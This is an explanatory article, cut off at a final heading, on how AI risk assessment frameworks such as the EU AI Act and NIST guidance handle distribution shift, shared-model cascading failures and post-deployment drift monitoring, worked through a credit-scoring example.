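# How AI risk assessment frameworks handle distribution shift and cascading failures

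## What an AI risk assessment does and which failures it can miss

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers assess a system before they sell it, and the organisations that buy it often do their own assessment. Much of the method comes from product safety and safety engineering, where engineers have long had to show that a machine is safe enough before anybody depends on it.

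Most assessors judge one system at a time, under the conditions they know when they assess it. Both habits can lead them to miss failures in AI systems. Because a model learns patterns from past data, it can go wrong when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers built and tested it on, a difference researchers call distribution shift. If many organisations rely on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, which is a common-cause failure. Trouble in one system can also set off trouble in others, which is a cascading failure. Whether assessors find these problems depends on what they do at each step and what the rules require.

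### Who sets the rules

Many guides to AI risk assessment already existed by late 2022. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) selected 16 from a November 2022 search, nine of them from government agencies, and noted that it was unclear how well any of them worked. Four families of guides matter most today, and they differ considerably in legal force.

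The EU AI Act is binding law. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product-safety legislation, with duties that increase with risk. The Act's *Annex III* lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble mentions the late arrival of technical standards, the duties for Annex III uses start only on 2 December 2027. A private company's model already on the market by then comes under those duties only if its design later changes significantly.

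CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write those technical standards, which are voluntary. A standard becomes harmonised once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows it is then presumed to conform with the Act. The draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

The main reference in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023 for voluntary use. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new label for AI.

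The international bodies ISO and IEC publish further standards, which are also voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk.

Financial supervisors were checking how banks control their models well before any of these texts existed. They use both binding rules, such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act on technology failures, and guidance that is not law but is risky for a bank to ignore.

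### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose ten lenders buy the same credit-scoring model from one company. The model places 80% of loan applicants in a low-risk band, where 2% default, and the other 20% in a high-risk band, where 12% default. The overall default rate is therefore 4% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%). Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it developed the model and put it on the market, and the lenders are deployers because they use it.

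What counts as harm in this example depends on the assessment. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so its assessor looks for harm to applicants, such as a solvent applicant whom a lender turns away or a group that gets worse scores for no good reason. The CEN-CENELEC draft is expressly not meant for managing risks to organisations themselves, and a bank's own losses are handled by its risk managers and its supervisor. The same bad score can therefore appear in two assessments as different kinds of harm, and the method itself doesn't require anyone to compare them.

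### The assessment cycle

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to do harm, and a risk is that hazard weighed by how probable and how severe the harm would be. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes writers on AI for using the two words interchangeably and for confusing risk assessment with risk management. Khlaaf defines assessment as identifying, evaluating and reporting a system's risks, and management as the continuous process around it. The European texts describe that whole process. The steps below follow the draft standard and the Act's rule on risk management, as given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition that includes the July 2026 amendments.

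The provider first defines the system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions it specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The credit model's purpose is to sort loan applicants by their risk of default. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a lender using the score to decide whom to hire.

The assessor next identifies hazards, which are features of the system that could cause harm, and traces how each might harm a person. Suppose the model lowers scores for gaps in an applicant's income history. A self-employed applicant with irregular but ample earnings then gets a poor score, and a loan officer relies on it to deny a loan the applicant could have repaid.

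The assessor then estimates the size of each risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it similarly, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but includes good consequences as well as bad. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two quantities. Some assessors multiply them, and others place each hazard on a grid of likelihood against severity. The choice matters for rare disasters, because multiplying almost any severity by a small enough probability can make the risk look modest.

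The provider needs acceptance criteria to judge whether an estimated risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. Defining them first helps prevent the provider from choosing thresholds to fit the results. The provider still mostly decides where the thresholds go. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria but leaves the acceptable levels open, so two careful providers could test the same credit model and reach different verdicts.

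When a risk is too high, the provider adds controls, which the Act ranks. The provider should first remove or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. It should then contain any risk it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the credit model, this could mean retraining it on better data about the self-employed, sending borderline cases to a human underwriter, and telling lenders which applicants the model scores poorly.

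Some risk remains after these steps, and the provider must judge whether this residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act does not define "acceptable". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, links the term to precaution, proportionality and the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In safety practice, this principle means reducing a risk until the next reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. The principle guides the provider, who must still judge when that point has been reached.

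Risk assessment is meant to continue through monitoring for as long as the system is in use. The provider collects and reviews data from that use and evaluates any risks they reveal that the earlier analysis missed.

### Three assumptions

The assessor has to make assumptions at three points in this cycle: estimating a probability requires fixing some conditions, studying a system requires drawing a boundary around it, and publishing a result requires letting it stand for a while. Khlaaf argues for even tighter boundaries. Because general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, Khlaaf considers their risks intractable to evaluate and recommends borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the specific conditions under which a system should behave properly. Problems can still arise from what happens outside the boundary once the assessor has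 drawn it.

**Conditions resemble the test data.** This assumption enters when the assessor estimates probabilities and runs tests. A probability of harm is always a probability under some set of conditions. If one divides the future, crudely, into normal times and crises, the full figure is

P(harm) = P(normal) × P(harm | normal) + P(crisis) × P(harm | crisis)

where the upright bar means "given". Tests on past applicants from ordinary years inform only one of these terms, P(harm | normal). An assessor who reports that term as the whole risk has assumed either that no crisis will come or that the model will be just as reliable in one.

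A risk assessment can miss failures that occur in a crisis, when an emergency changes the data, the demand and the available fallbacks together. In a deep recession, the ten lenders would see applicants whose past records are a weaker guide to their future. They might also see many more applicants, while the underwriters who were supposed to catch the model's mistakes run out of time. Failures would become more severe as well as more likely, because a control that works on ten doubtful cases a day may be useless on a thousand.

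NIST warns in its framework that risks measured in a laboratory may differ significantly from those in real operation, according to the summary in AnalystPrep's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a text for exam candidates. Khlaaf argues that most algorithmic assessments still audit a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will operate. Khlaaf wrote this in March 2023, before the AI Act became law. The Act ties testing to a system's intended purpose, which includes its conditions of use. However, a provider that describes those conditions only as ordinary lending can meet its thresholds without considering a recession.

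The assessor assumes that an AI system can be judged alone, both when defining what to assess and when judging the residual risk. Product-safety law encourages this assumption because its natural unit is the product. The "overall" residual risk covers all the hazards of one AI system, not the risk from all the systems in a market.

An assessment of a single system can miss system-wide risk, the harm that arises from many systems together. Suppose a self-employed applicant can choose among ten lenders. If one wrongly refuses, the applicant loses an afternoon and tries another. But if all ten use the same model, the others will refuse too, for the same reason. The harm is then much worse, even though the model's score and error rate are the same, and nothing in the first lender's file shows that the other nine use that model. Ten favourable assessments would not be ten independent opinions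 either, because they could all share one blind spot.

An advantage of a shared model is that a provider who finds the flaw in time can fix it for all ten lenders at once. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or through technical information. A design change can correct poor treatment of income gaps, but it is much harder to see which change would address the fact that ten lenders bought the same product.

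The draft European standard covers interactions with other systems to a limited extent. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, taken from the Act, includes use that results from interaction with other AI systems. But the definition covers only use that departs from the intended purpose, so it excludes the ten lenders, who are all using the model exactly as instructed.

Khlaaf describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Hardware engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a machine could fail and with what effect. Khlaaf objects that this emphasis on parts misses failures that emerge only from the system as a whole. The same objection applies to assessing a credit market lender by lender, although Khlaaf was not writing about markets.

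**The result stays valid until the next review.** The provider relies on this assumption from the time it judges residual risk until it next looks at the evidence. The assumption hides temporal failures, which arise because time has passed since the assessment. Ordinary changes can cause them. Lenders change whom they advertise to, wages and prices move, applicants learn what improves their scores, and a band that was once correctly labelled low-risk slowly fills with people who are not low-risk.

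Many of the early frameworks gave little help with this. In the table Xia and colleagues compiled, six of the 16 frameworks covered every stage of a system's life and seven did not specify any stages. The Canadian government's impact assessment tool covered planning, design and testing, and Pennsylvania's stopped at design. The AI Act is stronger because it makes risk management a continuous process with regular review and formally includes monitoring. But Article 9 sets no interval between reviews, and a lender may not learn that a loan has gone bad until a year or more after the model scored the applicant.

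## How changing conditions degrade a model, slowly and in a crisis

A credit model's error rate can change after testing because the mix of applicants changes, or because similar applicants start to repay differently. These changes can happen over years or within weeks, and the speed matters because a lender needs time to find out which loans go bad.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe the data a model meets as a joint distribution, written P(x, y). For the credit model, x is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history, and y is whether the applicant later defaults. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

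P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is the mix of applicants. The second, P(y | x), is the chance that an applicant with particular inputs will default, which the model estimates from past data.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A lender that starts advertising to students will see more short credit histories, but a short history still indicates the same risk of default. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. After a sharp rise in interest rates, an applicant with the same income and debts is more likely to default, so the old score understates the risk.

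Label shift is easier to see if the distribution is split as P(y) × P(x | y) instead. One outcome becomes more or less common, while the cases within each outcome still look the same. This often happens in medicine, where a disease can become rarer without its symptoms changing. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes an X-ray system whose F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 in a hospital. (F1 combines the share of abnormal images a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training data but only 27.9% of the hospital's test images.

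A rarer condition lowers F1 by itself, because false alarms make up more of the images the system flags. If the system had started with 0.831 on both precision and recall, the smaller share of abnormal images would have cut F1 to about 0.74, which is half the drop. Other changes would have to explain the rest, and the paper suggests several, including different scanners. Many of the cases the system missed were rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of its training images.

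The same definitions cover a model that moves to a new place, as the X-ray system did. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A provider that tests its credit model on one lender's customers may therefore face a shift at the other nine lenders on the first day.

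### The same model at 4, 6, 8 and 12%

The table starts from the ten lenders' original figures and shows what happens when the mix of bands changes, when the default rate in each band doubles, and when both happen together.

| Conditions | Share in low / high band | Default rate in low / high band | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At assessment | 80% / 20% | 2% / 12% | 4% |
| Riskier mix | 60% / 40% | 2% / 12% | 6% |
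| Doubled default rates | 80% / 20% | 4% / 24% | 8% |
| Both | 60% / 40% | 4% / 24% | 12% |

The riskier mix is a covariate shift. It might happen because a rival bank tightens its rules and the people it refuses apply to the ten lenders. The overall rate rises to 6% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12%), but the model is still as accurate about each band. A lender that set its interest rates by band still has the right rates, although it may end up with more risky loans than it wanted.

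Doubled default rates are a concept shift, and they do more damage. A lender that charged low-risk borrowers enough to cover a 2% default rate now loses money on them. The applications don't reveal the change, since borrowers still split 80/20 between the bands. The model's ranking also remains valid, because the high-risk band is still six times as risky as the other. Its AUC rises slightly, from 0.708 to 0.717, so a lender that watched only this measure would see a small improvement.

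Calling a model "robust" is therefore too vague on its own. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that an assessor has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. If default rates double, the credit model's ranking still holds, but the default rates it assigns to each band become too low.

Taken separately, the two changes add two and four percentage points, which suggests a combined rate of 10%. The actual rate is 12%, because the doubled rates apply to a larger high-risk group and the effects therefore multiply (1.5 × 2 = 3). An assessor who examines each change on its own and adds the results will understate the combined increase.

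Label shift can be hard to tell apart from concept shift. Suppose the overall default rate doubles to 8%, but defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. The default rate then rises to about 4.1% in the low-risk band and 22.2% in the high-risk band, while the high-risk band grows only from 20% to 21.7% of applicants. A lender could hardly distinguish this from the case in the third row of the table.

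### When a model changes its own data

A lender finds out whether someone defaults only if it lends to them. If the ten lenders refuse everybody in the high-risk band, their records will show a 2% default rate on the loans they made and no repayment data for the people they turned away. The true default rate in the high-risk band could fall from 12% to 6% without any of them noticing. They would go on refusing many people who would have repaid, and no loss would appear in their accounts. If the provider retrains the model on those records, it will have no evidence to correct the old estimate.

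This is feedback, in which a model's decisions change the data it later receives. Sharing a model makes the problem worse because all ten lenders refuse the same people. If the lenders used different models, some of those people would get a loan elsewhere, and their repayments would show that the first lender was wrong to refuse them. A lender can break the loop by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but at a 12% default rate it would lose about one in eight of those loans.

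Feedback can also make a prediction come true. An applicant whom all ten lenders refuse may turn to more expensive credit, miss a payment and have a worse record at the next application. In a hospital, acting on a good prediction can make it look like a mistake. If a nurse acts on a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the patient may never develop it, and the records then show a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn to stop warning about the patients who benefit most from warnings.

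The AI Act requires systems that continue to learn after release to include measures that reduce the risk of biased outputs from feedback loops, as Tamponi and colleagues note. However, a provider can also freeze a credit model and replace it every year or two with a version trained on newer loans. The same loop then operates more slowly, from one version to the next.

### What can be guaranteed without new outcomes

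Lenders would like to know how wrong a model could be in new conditions before they see any defaults. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for models that sort cases into two classes. For any such model h,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

The old error is the share of cases the model got wrong in the original conditions, which the provider knows from testing. The full theorem adds a term for sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the samples grow.

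The divergence, d, measures how much the two populations differ in ways that matter to this type of model. Any two models of this type disagree about some share of the old applicants and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of models. Analysts can estimate it without knowing who defaulted, because they only compare models' outputs with each other. They usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones, and the better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

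The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new conditions that any single model of the type could reach. If λ is large, no model of that type works well in both, and training on old data alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new conditions.

The proof uses h*, the model with the lowest joint error. In the new conditions, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the old conditions, where it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

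An analyst can measure the first two terms before any new loan goes bad, but not λ, because part of it is an error rate in the new conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires at least some cases from the new conditions with known outcomes.

In the credit example, a crude rule that predicts everyone will repay is wrong exactly as often as people default, so its old error is 4%. Even high-risk applicants mostly repay, so no rule that uses only the two bands does better. If default rates double while the mix of bands stays the same, d is zero and λ is 12% (4% + 8%). The upper limit is then 16%, above the true error of 8%. But an analyst without new outcomes would see only that the inputs had not changed. If they assumed that the rule's error was still 4%, they would calculate λ as 8% and the limit as 12%. If default rates had quadrupled,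 the inputs would still have looked the same, but the true error would have been 16%, above the calculated limit.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the relation between inputs and outcomes to differ little from one setting to another in practice. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people generally agree on what spam is. A lender entering a recession has much less reason to think the signs of a safe borrower are unchanged.

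If P(y | x) stays the same, analysts can also correct for a change in the mix by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new population. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for models weighted this way. When the mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40, each past low-risk applicant gets a weight of 0.75 (60/80) and each past high-risk applicant a weight of 2 (40/20). The reweighted records give a default rate of 6%, which is correct if only the mix has changed. If default rates have doubled as well, the method still gives 6%, half the true figure. Analysts can therefore show that the inputs have changed long before they can show whether the model is still right.

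### Slow degradation

A model can degrade even when its data seem calm. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets. The models had to predict flight delays at 15 US airports, waiting times at four outpatient units, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that worked well at the start. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, moved forward by a random number of days and calculated

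relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at deployment

A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% degraded, some mildly and gradually, others suddenly. Some models worked well for a year and then failed quickly, with no particular change in the data to explain it. Others kept a low typical error while the gap between their best and worst results widened, so the average hid a growing number of bad predictions. The type of model also mattered, since on one dataset a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout while a neural network began to fail after a year.

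Vela and colleagues conclude that such "AI aging" is separate from drift and that its causes should be corrected in the models. The results don't require the second conclusion. Two models trained on the same data can learn different rules, and a small shift hurts only the model whose rule fails for the new cases. Some failures may also occur because a random forest, one of the four model types, predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can never predict a share price higher than any in its training data.

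Checking inputs for drift cannot prove whether a model still works, because the model may fail while its inputs are stable or keep working as they drift. In medicine, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the shifts that do harm.

None of the 32 datasets concerned loans. Credit is probably harder in one respect, because a lender may wait a year or more for the ground truth (the real outcome it can check a prediction against), while an airline knows within hours whether a flight left late.

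Vela and colleagues point out that regular retraining, the obvious remedy, needs a reliable trigger, a dependable method and constant access to recent ground truth. Retraining can also change how personal characteristics affect a model's predictions. In their hospital data, age and gender could raise the predicted waiting time, lower it or have no effect, depending on when the researchers trained the model. A lender may therefore learn little about one version of a model from a fairness check on the previous one.

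Someone also has to decide how much old data to keep. When the researchers trained a neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks. A longer history covers more of the seasons but includes more outdated cases. In Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, the best weighting of old and new data depends on how much the conditions differ and how many examples there are of each. After a sudden change, a lender's old outcomes are least useful, and few new ones are available yet.

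A language model's training data stop at a certain date, so the model can become outdated unless it can look up what happened afterwards. Suppose a lender uses one to sort the payments in bank statements into wages, benefits or transfers. If the government introduces a new benefit after that date, the language model may record it as a transfer, and the lender's credit model will then receive an income figure that is too low.

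A provider can also replace a language model with a new version under the same name. This changes the model but not P(x) or P(y | x). The lender's test results and the old error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound then apply to a version the lender no longer uses. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the lender may not know to test again.

### Sudden change in a crisis

Gradual drift leaves a lender some time to learn from its results. Suppose the default rate in the low-risk band rises steadily from 2% to 4% over five years. A lender using year-old figures will underestimate the rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the same rise happens within three months, year-old figures will show 2% when the true rate is 4%.

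A crisis also adds to the underwriters' workload. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month and has underwriters review the 200 in the high-risk band. If a recession doubles applications and puts 40% of them in that band, there are 800 to review. If the lender has also lost a quarter of its underwriters, each remaining underwriter has more than five times as many cases as before. They can rush, rely on the model's score or leave applicants waiting. Applicants can't fall back on another lender that has the same model and the same backlog.

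Assessors can easily underestimate how likely such a combination is. If a riskier mix of applicants and a doubling of default rates each occur in one year out of ten, and the two are independent, they will coincide about once a century. But if recessions cause both, and a recession comes once a decade, they will coincide once a decade.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system, in the early months of COVID-19. From three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

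Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would amount to only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker than before, a model that handled COVID-19 badly, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is not possible to tell which from their data.

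Correct alerts could also have caused problems, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The pause relieved the nurses but left them without the tool during an emergency. The study has no staffing figures, so it cannot show how much staff shortages added to the nurses' burden.

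Credit records changed for a different reason. The CARES Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2020, let many borrowers pause their payments. If a borrower had been up to date before an agreed pause, the lender had to keep reporting the account as up to date. A clean record could then belong to someone who was paying as usual or to someone who had lost a job and was paying nothing. The same input therefore no longer carried the same information about future defaults, which is a concept shift. Relief also delayed or prevented some defaults, so a model trained on loans from 2020 could underestimate how much losing a job normally raises the risk of default.

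Information can also be out of date before an emergency begins. A disputed wartime example is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Some military staff reportedly expected Palantir's Maven software to flag outdated information, but a company spokesperson denied that Palantir was responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it (凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error.

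## Detecting shift after deployment

As the economy changes, a lender can watch for signs that its model no longer fits. Monitoring takes six steps. The lender or the provider chooses a baseline, logs the model's inputs and outputs, computes a statistic that compares the log with the baseline, sets a threshold for an alarm, investigates any alarm, and acts on the result. The main difficulty in credit is that defaults, the most informative data, arrive about a year late.

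### From baseline to action

The baseline is a set of cases from a period when the model worked acceptably, such as the test data or the first months of use. An analyst who uses the previous month instead can miss slow drift. For example, if the share of applicants in the high-risk band rises by one percentage point a month, it doubles from 20% to 40% in 20 months, but the analyst never sees a change of more than one point.

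A useful log holds each applicant's inputs, the score, the model version and, eventually, whether the applicant repaid. Credit models often sort values such as income into groups. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) advises banks to also check the raw values, which can shift while the groups still look stable.

Raising the threshold for flagging shift reduces the time analysts spend on harmless changes, but a failing model then stays in use for longer.

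An alarm shows that the data have changed but not why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for its marketing, everybody gains an enquiry, and many people look riskier although their finances have not changed. A lender that did not investigate the alarm might refuse them credit.

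The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If the applicants have changed, the provider may need to retrain the model, but if a broken data feed has set incomes to zero, someone has to repair it. Meanwhile, the lender can send more cases to underwriters or stop using the score. Somebody needs the authority to make these decisions before an alarm occurs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) discusses three recent detection methods and concludes that none of them connects its alarms to a procedure for responding.

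### Comparing inputs

The cheapest check compares current inputs with the baseline, because it needs no outcomes. Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides applicants into groups, called bins, and computes

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of applicants in bin i at the baseline, pᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. When the ten lenders' mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40,

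PSI = (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.0575 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.196

Analysts customarily treat a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change. The ten lenders' shift therefore counts as small, although it raises the overall default rate by half, from 4% to 6%. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. The lenders' high-risk share would have to reach 40.5% to cross that cut-off and about 43% to cross 0.25.

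Other measures give a different impression of the same shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one based on effect sizes, differences scaled by the normal variation in the data. Its value here is 0.5, five times their recommended threshold for practical significance. They also suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is 80% here and much easier to explain to a manager.

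Fixed cut-offs also ignore the number of applicants. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the approximate distribution of the PSI when nothing has changed:

PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

Here n and m are the sizes of the two samples, B is the number of bins, and χ² is the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. With ten bins and 200 applicants in each sample, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each, it would exceed 0.0034 by chance only 5% of the time. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample and at least five expected cases in every bin before relying on the formula.

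*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single sparse bin can dominate the population stability index (PSI) and set off a false alarm. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of applicants adds almost 0.1 by itself, and a bin that is empty in only one sample makes the PSI infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two, but it is somewhat less sensitive. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 cases per sample, it detected a change 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the PSI.

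Two-sample tests measure how unlikely a difference between two samples would be if both came from the same population. In a permutation test, the analyst pools the samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the proportion of splits in which the groups differ at least as much as the real samples did. That proportion is the p-value, and a small one suggests a real change.

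In large samples, however, these tests flag trivial changes. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so an analyst would normally reject the hypothesis of no change. The PSI is only about 0.0001.

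The results of all these measures depend on the baseline. In the slow drift described above, a lender that compared each month's data with the previous month's would never see a PSI as high as 0.001, but one that compared it with the original data would see a PSI of 0.196 by the end.

If default rates double while the mix stays at 80/20, every pᵢ equals qᵢ and the PSI is exactly 0. Because the inputs are the same, any other comparison of them would also miss this more damaging change, which can't be detected until loans default.

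### Tracking errors over time

Comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal shift, but slowly. Lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so they must wait a year for complete results on any month's loans.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up excesses that might look like noise in any single month:

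Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

For a lender, xₜ is the default rate on loans made in month t, μ is the expected rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The analyst raises an alarm when S passes a limit h.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and expects 4% to default. Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The analyst sets k at 2 points and h at 3. If the true rate jumps to 8%, each month adds about 2 points (8 − 4 − 2) to S, which passes h with the second month's loans. The lender has to wait a year to see whether those loans default, so the alarm comes about 14 months after the change. By then the lender has made 14,000 loans, and about 560 more of them will default than the model predicted.

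Pooling the outcomes of all ten lenders would reduce the noise, but the outcomes would still take as long to arrive. Missed first payments would give an earlier signal, although payment pauses like those of 2020 can hide it.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, does not need an expected rate. It keeps a window of recent errors, which grows while conditions are stable, and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part, so the error estimate is soon based on recent cases.

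An analyst who checks for a change every day has many chances to be misled. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that allows for this. It goes off when

lower limit on average error since deployment > upper limit on original error + tolerance

The analyst chooses the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, and that limit holds however often they check. A tolerance lets them ignore deterioration too small to matter.

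This method still needs true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by having a second model guess the missing outcomes, then using the few known outcomes to correct the estimated error rate. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 5% on the unchecked cases and 6% on the checked cases, where the true rate is 8%. The guesses put the rate 2 percentage points too low on the checked cases, so the estimate for the unchecked cases is raised from 5% to 7%.

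Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the correct answer was known for one question and unknown for 15. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error since deployment passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the version that used only known answers. Both were slow partly because the good early results held down the average error. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would delay detection further.

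The method suits tasks where correct answers are expensive to get but available without a long wait. For example, a lender can pay a clerk to check today whether a language model sorted a bank payment correctly. The method doesn't suit predictions of loan default, because nobody can find out today whether a new loan will default next year.

### Estimating performance without ground truth

A lender can also use current inputs and the model's own predictions to estimate how well the model is doing. The simplest estimate is the average default rate the model predicts for the latest applicants. The table compares this rate with the PSI and the true default rate in the four conditions from the credit example.

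| Conditions | PSI | Default rate the model predicts | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At assessment | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Riskier mix | 0.196 | 6% | 6% |
| Doubled default rates | 0 | 4% | 8% |
| Both | 0.196 | 6% | 12% |

Like the reweighting of past loans, the prediction is correct only while each band keeps its old default rate.

Reweighting can also go wrong when the inputs are faulty. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They simulated two reasons why the records might show less activity: either users had become less active, or they were as active as before but a fault in the data pipeline had set activity to zero for half of the records.

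When behaviour had changed, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had not changed. After the pipeline fault, reweighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. It had treated active users with missing records as inactive.

Another method, optimal transport, matches each current record to an old one and uses that record's known outcome. It assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. Its results were the reverse of the other method's, with an error of 0.05 after the pipeline fault and 0.41 after the change in behaviour. When both problems occurred together, assuming no change gave a smaller error than either method.

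Leest and colleagues propose recreating known pipeline faults in old data with known outcomes, and adjusting separately for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in their tests, but it requires engineers to record what went wrong in the pipeline. The tests used simulated faults, and a real lender may not know about all the faults in its pipeline.

### False alarms

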